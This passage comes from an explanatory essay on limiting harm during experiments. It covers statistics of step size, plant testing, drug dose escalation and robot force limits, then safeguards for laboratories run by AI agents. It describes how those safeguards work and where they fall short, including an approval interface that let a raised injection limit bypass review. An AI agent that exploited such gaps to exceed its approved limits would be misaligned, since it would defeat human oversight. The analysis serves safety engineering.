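Small steps require more data, because the effect shrinks while the gauge error stays the same. Suppose the agent wants to know the slope of the pressure to within 0.05 bar per kilowatt, with 95% confidence. It takes n readings at one power and n more at a power that is Δ kilowatts higher, then divides the difference between the two averages by Δ. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.2√(2/n)/Δ. Setting 1.96 times that equal to 0.05 gives

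n = 2 × (1.96 × 0.2 / (0.05Δ))² ≈ 123/Δ².

A step of 1 kW therefore needs about 123 readings at each power level, and a step of 0.1 kW needs about 12,300. At one reading a minute, the first experiment takes about four hours and the second 17 days.

Whether small steps are safer overall depends on how the harm from each reading grows with the size of the step. In the table, the agent starts from 3 kW, and only the readings at the higher power do harm. The totals are approximate.

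| Step | Readings at the higher power | Total harm if each reading does Δ² units | Total harm if each reading does 1 unit | Does the tank burst? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kW | 12,300 | 123 | 12,300 | No |
| 0.5 kW | 492 | 123 | 492 | No |
| 1 kW | 123 | 123 | 123 | No |
| 2 kW | 31 | 123 | 31 | No |
| 2.5 kW | 20 | 123 | 20 | Yes, at once |

If harm grows with the square of the step, the total harm is the same for every step size. Harm often grows roughly this way for small steps in either direction from a process's best setting. If every trial does a fixed amount of harm, such as spoiling a batch, large steps are better. If harm begins at a threshold, small steps that stay below it are better because they do no harm.

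More generally, if harm per reading scales as Δ^k, total harm scales as Δ^(k−2), so smaller steps reduce the total only when k is greater than 2. When harm per reading combines terms with different values of k, an intermediate step can be best. For example, if each reading does 1 + Δ⁴ units of harm, with Δ in kW, the total is lowest at 1 kW, at about 246 units, compared with about 520 at 2 kW and 12,300 at 0.1 kW.

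Engineers make a similar choice when they design test signals. They can limit a signal's power (the average of its square), which suits harm that grows with the square of the signal, or its amplitude (its peak), which suits harm that starts at a threshold. *Input Design for System Identification via Convex Relaxation* (2010) notes that the real limit is often on amplitude, both in industry and in biomedical experiments. Engineers need some limit, because an experiment designed only for accuracy will push the system as hard as possible. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025) warns that a driving profile designed this way may demand very large accelerations and speeds.

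The formula for n also assumes that a small step produces a proportionally small effect, but sometimes it produces none. A robot pushing a 2 kg box across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 must push with about 10 newtons to move it. A million pushes of 5 newtons would not show how the box slides. Similarly, no number of readings at 3 and 3.1 kW would reveal the vent.

### Testing a plant while it runs

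Some controllers in chemical plants rely on a model of how each valve and heater affects the process. Engineers usually build this model by disturbing the plant while it is making its product. Rivera, Braun and Mittelmann (2002), in *Constrained Multisine Inputs for Plant-Friendly Identification of Chemical Processes*, describe a "plant-friendly" test as one that produces a suitable model in an acceptable time while keeping the inputs and outputs within limits the user sets. They note that, in theory, the test should be long and use strong signals, while the plant's engineers would prefer no disturbance at all.

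The test signal is a sum of sine waves. For a linear plant, what the designer can learn from the test depends on the signal's power at each frequency, not on when each wave peaks, so the designer can stagger the peaks to make the signal gentler. Rivera and colleagues compared several ways of staggering the peaks on a simulated plant with one input and one output. The three signals in the table have the same power at every frequency.

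| How the designer times the waves | Highest input | Largest single move | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a standard formula | 1.75 | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| To lower the peak | 0.76 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| To lower the peak, with moves capped at 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1.39 |

The cap halved the largest move and widened the output's range by less than 1%, although the input's peak rose by about a quarter. So a designer can sometimes make an action slower while losing almost no information. Another signal kept the output within a range of 0.98, but it needed moves of up to 1.57. To calculate this signal, the designer also needed the model of the plant that the test is supposed to provide. Rivera and colleagues suggest taking that model from earlier rounds of the same test.

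In *Progress in MPC Identification*, Zhu describes a test on a real refinery unit that separates heavy oil under vacuum. The refinery had built its first model by changing one input at a time, which took about 12 days around the clock. Zhu left the existing controller on and added small random steps to six inputs at once, on top of the controller's own adjustments. After 20 hours, the team first checked the model and adjusted some of the step sizes. They stopped the test at 52 hours. The new model included two links that the old one had missed, and the controller worked better with it.

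Leaving the controller on keeps the outputs near their targets, but it also creates confounding. When a disturbance changes the output, the controller responds by changing the input, so the two move together even though the input didn't cause the original change. The cautious operator of the outdoor tank confounded its records in the same way. Zhu warns that without added test signals, a model fitted to such data may describe the inverse of the controller instead of the plant. The random switches solve this because they don't depend on the disturbance.

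The case shows that a gentle test can also be short if it moves several inputs together. However, Zhu's company sells the testing software, and the paper gives no figures for how much each test disturbed production.

Too much caution can ruin a test. *Development and Application of an Integrated MPC Technology* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2008) describes a plan to test a Chinese plant that makes a raw material for polyester by moving all 17 inputs together for 50 hours with the controller off. But the plant was running 30% above its design capacity, and its worried operators allowed only some inputs to move at a time and repeatedly interrupted the test. The team got three ten-hour tests instead, and most of the resulting models received the lowest of four grades. For some links between inputs and outputs, the team had to use a model that was many years old. On a simpler part of the same plant,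 an 11-hour test gave usable models for most links.

An agent can also adjust the size of its test signals as it learns. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) describes a method that can start without informative data. It begins with a wide range of possible models and a correspondingly cautious signal. At each step, it chooses inputs that balance the cost of running the system against what the agent would learn, while keeping the output within safe limits with high probability. As data narrow the range of models, the method permits stronger signals.

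Liu and Khosravi tested the method only in simulation and assume the system is linear and stable. On the tank, assuming linearity would be as dangerous as giving SafeOpt the wrong slope limit. Once readings at low power had shown that the slope was below 0.6 bar per kilowatt, the method would permit a step from 3 to 5.5 kW.

### Raising the dose in human trials

The first people to take a new drug face a similar risk, because nobody knows exactly how the human body will respond to it. The European Medicines Agency's 2017 guideline on limiting the risks of early drug trials covers all four dimensions of magnitude.

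| Dimension | What the guideline asks for |
|---|---|
| Size | A low starting dose, a maximum increase from one group to the next, and a maximum exposure |
| Speed | For drugs given into a vein, possibly a slow infusion instead of a quick injection, so that staff can stop it |
| Duration | A maximum period of repeated dosing, chosen in the light of results from single doses |
| Share | One person receives the drug before the rest of the group |

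Researchers can derive a drug's starting dose from the highest dose that did animals no harm, or from the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. They usually then reduce it by a safety factor. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally be too low to produce the drug's intended effect. Researchers then raise the dose from one group to the next, usually by multiplying it. Ten doublings are enough to go from a thousandth of the full dose to the full dose. Increases should be smaller where the effect rises steeply with the dose, or where staff might not notice a problem before it became irreversible.

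Before each increase, the team reviews the results from all earlier groups. In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe but less dangerous ones. The team also checks the highest level measured in any individual, rather than the group's average, against the maximum allowed exposure. This check is stricter than the limits in the many learning methods that restrict only average harm.

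These trials have a good safety record. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues analyzed early trials that Pfizer ran in its own clinics between 2004 and 2011, The Pharmaceutical Journal reports. Among 11,028 healthy participants who received a drug, there were 34 serious adverse events, none of them life-threatening, and no deaths. The analysis has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this safety came from raising doses slowly rather than from animal tests or careful choice of drugs. It also covers only one company, and its results may not apply to biological drugs such as antibodies.

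Giving the drug to one person first is a weak test for uncommon reactions. If one person in ten reacts badly, the first volunteer has a 90% chance of being fine. Even in a group of six, there is about a 53% chance that nobody will react badly.

### Limiting a robot's force and speed

For robots that work near people, the international specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, describes two main ways to limit magnitude. The robot can slow down and stop as a person approaches, or it can move gently enough that contact does no injury. For the second approach, the specification treats the body as a spring. The peak force of a collision is then

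F = v√(μk), where μ = 1/(1/m + 1/M).

Here v is the collision speed, k is the stiffness of the body part that is hit, and m and M are the effective masses of the robot and that body part. For the chest, the specification gives a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. It permits 140 newtons of steady pressure there and twice as much in a brief impact. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could therefore hit someone's chest at up to about 0.63 metres per second. For a 40 kg arm, the limit falls to 0.40 metres per second.

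The specification's separate limits on pressure are based largely on an experiment in which researchers pressed a blunt probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Pain normally starts well before injury, so the limits leave a useful margin. But they don't make a robot safe if it is holding a knife. They also apply only to direct contact, so they don't prevent a slow, gentle arm from pushing a pan of hot oil off a table.

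An engineer can build these limits into the motors and brakes, so they hold even when the robot's predictions are wrong, which is important while it is still learning. The tank's equivalent would be a heater that can't deliver more than 5 kW, though an engineer would choose that figure only after learning about the vent.

### When a small action does great harm

In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended to activate regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated. Within minutes, the volunteers' immune systems began releasing large amounts of inflammatory signals. All six went into intensive care with several organs failing. They all survived, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*.

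The dose in the 2006 trial was small compared with what was safe for monkeys, but far above the threshold for people. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist Stimulation* (Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues, 2018) describes later research in which concentrations like those in the trial made human cells release the maximum amount of inflammatory signals. Lower concentrations caused no release but still activated the regulatory cells. In a later trial, volunteers received between 1/1,000 and 1/14 of the 2006 dose and had no adverse effects. A trial that started at those doses and worked upward could have found the intended effect without the harm.

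The antibody was also a trigger, because most of the damage came from the immune response it set off. The size of an action is a poor predictor of its consequences when the system supplies the energy. A match starts the same fire as a blowtorch, and raising the power from 5 to 5.01 kW adds the same extra 2 bar of pressure in the tank as raising it to 6 kW.

Giving the drug to fewer volunteers at first would have helped even though everyone was wrong about the dose. Staff infused the volunteers in quick succession, and the first was already ill when the sixth received the drug. If they had waited after the first infusion, they could have spared the other five. The European Medicines Agency issued the first version of its guideline the following year. In the current version, the agency expects researchers to observe the first person in each group for a period before dosing the others.

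*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* explains that TGN1412 bound to the regulatory cells it was meant for, but also to effector memory T cells, which can drive inflammation. Such off-target interventions are common. They are also called "fat-hand" interventions, after the image of a hand too big to press only one button. Choo and colleagues mention the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which often alters genes other than the intended one, and psychology experiments, which tend to affect more than one mental state.

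In the model that Choo and colleagues propose, each attempted action hits a random set of variables. The result reveals the direction of an arrow between two variables only if the action hits exactly one of them. Suppose an agent tries to set one variable but also hits its neighbour 90% of the time. Only one attempt in ten is informative, so the agent needs ten on average instead of one, and nearly all of them disturb both variables.

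Choo and colleagues designed an algorithm for choosing actions in this setting. Its expected cost exceeds that of the best possible strategy, judged on the hardest graph that fits the observations, by a factor that grows only as the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of variables. To use the algorithm, an agent must know how likely each action is to separate any two variables, and must see afterwards which variables the action hit. Choo and colleagues accept that agents may not be able to see this in many real applications. Their model also gives an action the same cost whatever it hits, so it can't represent an action that is usually harmless but occasionally hits something vital.

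In an unstable system, even a tiny disturbance keeps growing. If it grows by 10% a minute, a disturbance of 0.01 bar passes 1 bar after 49 minutes. Making the original action ten times smaller delays this by only 24 minutes. An agent that experiments on such a system has to keep something in place that counteracts disturbances, as the refinery did by leaving its controller on.

Some harm appears only after the experiment seems to have gone well. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses 100 times higher than people received, and a pilot study of 43 patients, who took it for two or four weeks, showed no sign of liver damage at first. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived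 only because they received liver transplants. The drug had been accumulating in the patients' DNA. The stopping rule worked as intended, but the warning that triggered it came weeks too late.

How long an agent should wait between trials depends on how the effects of its actions accumulate. If each trial adds an amount d and a fraction r of the total remains when the next one starts, the total approaches d/(1 − r). Suppose each trial adds 0.3 bar to a tank at 2.5 bar. If half the extra pressure escapes between trials, the added pressure never exceeds 0.6 bar. If only a tenth escapes, the added pressure climbs towards 3 bar, and the tank bursts on the seventh trial, at about 4 bar. The steps are equally small in both cases, so the agent needs to know what is accumulating and limit the total as well as each step.

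### Random actions outside simulation

Random actions remove confounding, so they are convenient for collecting data for a causal model. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, trained models on records of several simulated agents that had to coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The agents' hidden intentions confounded the effects of their actions in the original records, so Ghosh replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. As the share of random actions rose, the recovered causal graphs became more accurate, and the models' errors when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways fell by up to a factor of 100.

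Ghosh calls this share the "interventional strength", but it measures how often actions are random, not how large they are. Suppose an operator always runs the tank at 3 kW, and a program replaces 5% of the settings with a random power between 0 and 6 kW. Each setting has a 0.8% chance of exceeding 5 kW, but the chance of bursting the tank within 100 settings is 57%. If the program instead added a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 kW to every setting, all of them would be random but none would exceed 3.3 kW. The agent would need more readings to measure the slope, and it would still not find the vent.

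Ghosh advises against uniform random interventions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, because they would disturb robots or other safety-critical systems whose failures have real consequences. The paper treats reducing intervention as a matter of both safety and efficiency. Even in simulation, random actions could break up the cooperation that the model was supposed to learn from, most visibly in the corridor. When Ghosh rearranged the simulated space, models trained with more random actions lost more accuracy. With 1% random actions, the typical error was 1.9 times as high as in the original layout, and with 99% it was 5.3 times as high. Ghosh suggests choosing interventions for a purpose instead of spreading them evenly over every possible action.

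## Laboratories run by AI agents

In a self-driving laboratory, software plans experiments and robots carry them out. Several of these laboratories now use agents built on language models, so safeguards have to work with real chemicals and DNA. Most of these agents carry out a protocol, search for a better recipe, or measure the effects of a few variables that people have approved. The published accounts don't show any of them building a causal model of the chemistry or biology they work on.

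Searching for a better recipe requires the least causal knowledge, because an agent can find a cheaper recipe without learning why it is cheaper. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

### An agent that tracked down a cause

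The clearest example of causal learning comes from *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), which describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a digital twin of a pipetting robot and simulates every block of commands before the robot runs it. In one test, an agent had to bring four dyes to a set strength. It planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, but the simulator rejected this because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is only 71.2 mm long. The agent then decided to mix the dye with seven tips and keep the eighth dry.

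The samples from tip 8 then came out 28% to 47% weaker than the rest, as if that tip were faulty. The agent stopped and designed a controlled experiment:

- With eight dry tips, all the samples had about the same strength.
- When tips 1 to 7 mixed the dye first, the sample from tip 8 was about 28% weaker than the others.
- When tips 2 to 8 mixed the dye first, tip 8 gave a normal reading and the sample from tip 1 was about 29% weaker.

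Tip 8 had been the only accurate one, because mixing left a film of dye inside the other tips, which added about 41% to the amount they delivered. Repeating the original procedure would never have revealed this, because the same error would have recurred. The agent had to change which tips it used for mixing and see whether the weak sample moved.

The simulator prevented a collision but could not predict the film of dye, because its builders had not included that effect. This is the circularity problem of simulators, and the plan that passed the simulation introduced the new error. In another test, the agent suspected poor mixing, and a person had to watch the video to discover that the tips were touching the bottom of the wells. All the tests used food colouring and water, so mistakes did no harm.

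### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles a much wider range of work. Its designers described it in *Nature* in November 2026. In the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, Jiang (2026) explains that specialized agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write code for the instruments, run them, analyse the results and revise the plan. Each instrument has a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard way to call it from code. Other software checks the programs, tracks the instruments' state and schedules their use.

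The designers demonstrated AutoDNA on detecting nucleic acids, making DNA with enzymes and testing for cancer. It also stored data in DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations. This is good evidence that the system can coordinate a long procedure, but not that every operation went well, since DNA storage usually relies on codes that can correct some errors.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies and interpreted some of the results. People also had to help with a few equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals.

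AutoDNA simulates the code its agents write before any instrument runs it. As Turner explains, this might catch a program that takes a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. The simulation checks how the laboratory carries out an experiment, not whether the experiment is a good idea.

### AutoLabs

AutoLabs has the narrower job of turning a scientist's written instructions into a protocol for Big Kahuna, a liquid-handling robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. This translation normally requires someone with a lot of training (PNNL, 2026). The scientist still decides what to test, so the agents don't need to learn cause and effect.

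In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) describe their system as a group of agents that correct their own work. They compared 20 configurations on five experiments, according to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025). R&D World reports that the physical robot fully carried out only two of the five. The final version's instructions always loaded onto the robot for the first four experiments and had occasional problems for the fifth, which used several plates, but loading correctly shows only that the robot can read the instructions.

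Before AutoLabs sends a protocol to the robot, a language model reviews it against a checklist and corrects any errors it finds. This helps catch slips, such as a missing step. It is a weaker safeguard against factual errors, because the reviewing model may make the same ones as the model that wrote the protocol.

### Operating limits that software enforces

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes protecting a laboratory with software that doesn't depend on the language model being right. People write the laboratory's limits as mathematical conditions on temperature, pressure, position and so on. Every planned action then goes through a sequence modelled on database transactions:

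1. The agent submits the change it wants to make.
2. The software reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. A digital twin simulates the whole path to the new state, since an experiment can break a limit on the way to a safe result.
4. The software checks the simulated path against the limits.
5. The robot acts, and the software aborts if the sensors differ too much from the prediction.
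6. The software confirms the result and releases the equipment.

If a step fails, the software cancels the action, logs what happened and restores the earlier state where it can. Restoring the earlier state works better for databases, which can undo a half-finished change, than for chemistry, where a robot can't unmix two chemicals. In a chemistry lab, most of the protection therefore has to come before a step fails.

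A second safeguard, called a control barrier function, works while the equipment is running. Let m be the margin left before a limit, which for the tank is 4 bar minus the pressure. The software allows only commands for which

rate of change of m ≥ −γm,

where γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar per minute at 3 bar, and by at most 0.01 bar per minute at 3.9 bar. When the agent asks for a faster change, the software substitutes the closest command that satisfies the condition. The pressure can then approach 4 bar but never cross it.

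The guarantee depends on knowing how each command affects the pressure. At 5 kW, the pressure is 3.5 bar and the condition allows a rise of 0.05 bar per minute. The simple rule would therefore allow the agent to raise the power by 0.1 kW per minute. As soon as it did, the vent would stick and the pressure would jump past the limit.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the whole design with a chemical reaction. An agent plans to add all the catalyst at once, the digital twin predicts that the temperature would shoot up to 300°C, and the software rejects the plan. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts. The twin can make this prediction only if someone already knows how much heat the reaction releases. For new reactions, the paper recommends cautious assumptions until experiments provide better data.

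The paper calls this a documented intervention, but it doesn't name the reaction or say where or when it happened. It reports no new experiments and leaves results from real deployments to later versions. VERID adopted some of the same ideas, including machine-checked limits, and its simulator stopped the eight-tip collision. This was a real test of one part of the design, though on a harmless task.

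*Safe-SDL* also proposes giving a laboratory more autonomy only after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. This is sensible but proves little about rare accidents. After 300 operations without an incident, the risk per operation could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a run as long as AutoDNA's storage test could have more than 100 incidents, if each hardware action counts as one operation.

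### Limits that people approve

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of protection on a real instrument. Before each series of measurements, an expert approves the goal, the method, which samples the agent may use and how many it may inject. The expert must also switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent can then work without asking about each step, but it can't command the instrument directly. It sends requests to software, which passes them on only if they are within the approved limits and the instrument is free.

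The chemists were looking for the best way to turn a simple compound, p-toluidine, into a dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidants in four amounts each, and the chemists reviewed the plan. People then prepared these 24 mixtures and four controls. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted them and decided which to repeat. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

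The agent found that potassium permanganate produced far more dye than the other oxidants, and a separate scripted analysis of the data gave the same ranking. The plate showed the effects of 24 interventions, but each mixture was made only once, and the agent did not build a model to predict the results of other mixtures.

The software refused or postponed 12 of the agent's requests, out of 465 calls it made to its tools.

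| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The series of measurements already existed | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet given permission to act | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

Only one of these refusals concerned the agent's authority, while the others prevented duplicates and clashes. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit, so those two checks never had to stop it. Nobody used the emergency stop either, and Liu and colleagues list it as untested.

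The trial also exposed a way around the limits. About 20 minutes after approving the series, the researcher asked for every sample and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved series, so the new limit went into the record without passing through the approval step. The series used exactly 20 injections, but another 12 took place outside it and did not count towards the limit.

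Because the agent measured every sample in the trial, Liu and colleagues could not tell how well it chooses among them. They therefore replayed the stored results in 23 simulated runs, using Claude Opus 5. With tight limits, the agent typically reached the best mixture at about its seventh injection, while a random order took 14.5 on average. In the single run where it could measure all 28 samples, it went through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st injection. A limit can therefore change how an agent searches as well as how much it searches. The study did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimization or other informed methods.

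### Looking for hazards before each task

The safeguards in *Safe-SDL* and in Liu and colleagues' system mostly check the agent's plan, whereas those in *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) check the surroundings. The robot in *PREVENT* drives around a chemistry laboratory and moves racks of samples. Such robots usually act as if nothing has gone wrong, and may not detect a dropped vial or a missing cap.

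PREVENT uses cameras, a gas sensor and two image models. The first model detects only whether a scene is hazardous. It learns what a normal scene looks like and treats any reasonable departure from it as a hazard. This is much like a stopping rule based on surprise, except that it can stop the robot before it acts, because the hazard is already visible. The second model identifies the hazard, and the robot then either continues or waits for a person's permission.

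The researchers first tested each sensor and model separately. The table shows how often each was right.

| Check | Driving to a station | Picking up a rack | Putting down a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that detects hazards | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| Model that names hazards | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| The same model without training on these scenes | 63% | 40% | 48% |
| Gas sensor | 88% | 90% | 90% |

They then ran the complete system 60 times, with hazards such as spills and broken glass in half the runs. It caught every hazard and raised no false alarms. A robot without the checks failed in all 30 of its runs with hazards, by hitting obstacles or handling labware unsafely. In runs without hazards, the checks made the tasks take 8%, 15% and 57% longer.

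This is the strongest test of a physical safeguard among these systems, but it is small. Although the safeguard missed none of the 30 hazards, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also staged the hazards, in the same three tasks they had used to train the models. Five of the naming model's errors came from scenes with both a spill and an obstruction, a combination missing from its training images. Veeramani and colleagues say that other tasks would need more training.

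The checks don't fully back each other up, either. When the robot is about to handle a rack, the second model looks at the scene only if the first has reported a hazard, so it can cancel a false alarm but can't catch a hazard that the first model missed. Small transparent objects caused most of the first model's errors when the robot was putting down a rack, and the gas sensor can't detect a small piece of clean glass because it gives off no vapour.

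### Allowed commands and harmless experiments

A command can satisfy every rule and still start a dangerous experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their checks "operational rather than chemical". The software checks whether the agent's method and sample are approved, but not whether the sample is hazardous.

In the dye experiment, most of the protection against chemical accidents came from human preparation and small quantities. Chemists had reviewed the mixtures and people had prepared them, so the agent could only choose which finished sample to measure. Each well held only about 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine, and a poor choice would waste an injection. Liu and colleagues propose letting the agent choose which mixture to prepare next, which would make the missing chemical check matter much more. They suggest adding a separate agent to assess hazards before people approve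 the limits.

The gap is just as wide in biology. A simulation can confirm that a robot will assemble a piece of DNA correctly, whether the DNA encodes a stored message or part of a dangerous virus. In a commentary published with the AutoDNA paper and quoted by Turner, James Zou distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity and calls for screening experiments before they start. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's designers, said the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with explicit human authorization and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

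Some designs include rules about materials. *Safe-SDL* proposes lists of permitted materials and rules against mixing incompatible chemicals. VERID also has compatibility rules, but its tests used only food colouring and water, so there were no dangerous combinations to reject. Delley and colleagues describe automatic screening of DNA and RNA as a future extension.

Such rules work best for hazards that chemists and biologists already know. They are less help with a new reaction, whose dangers may be unknown until the experiment is run. CIVeX does evaluate what an action would cause, but it needs a correct causal graph.

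### Accident records

*Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident in self-driving laboratories: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups that combined incompatible chemicals, and breaches of containment in biological experiments. It gives no source, date or place for any of them, so readers cannot check what happened or how serious it was. The list does show which failures the designers of these systems worry about.

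Scientific errors are better documented. In 2023, researchers reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Their paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Nobody was hurt, but a mistake about what a robot has made can become a safety problem if the next step relies on it.

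*Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced an unwanted compound with the same mass as the intended one. The instrument identified molecules by mass and could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement. Without it, a digital twin would have recorded the wrong contents, and every later safety check would have relied on that record.

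A lack of well-documented accidents is only weak evidence that these laboratories are safe. The published tests used food colouring, tiny samples, nucleic acids and common solvents, so a serious accident was unlikely whatever the agent did. Robots that can't detect a dropped vial will also leave some accidents out of their logs. *Safe-SDL* recommends that laboratories report near misses and count incidents per hour of operation. A list of accidents alone can't provide that rate, because it doesn't show how many hours the laboratories ran.
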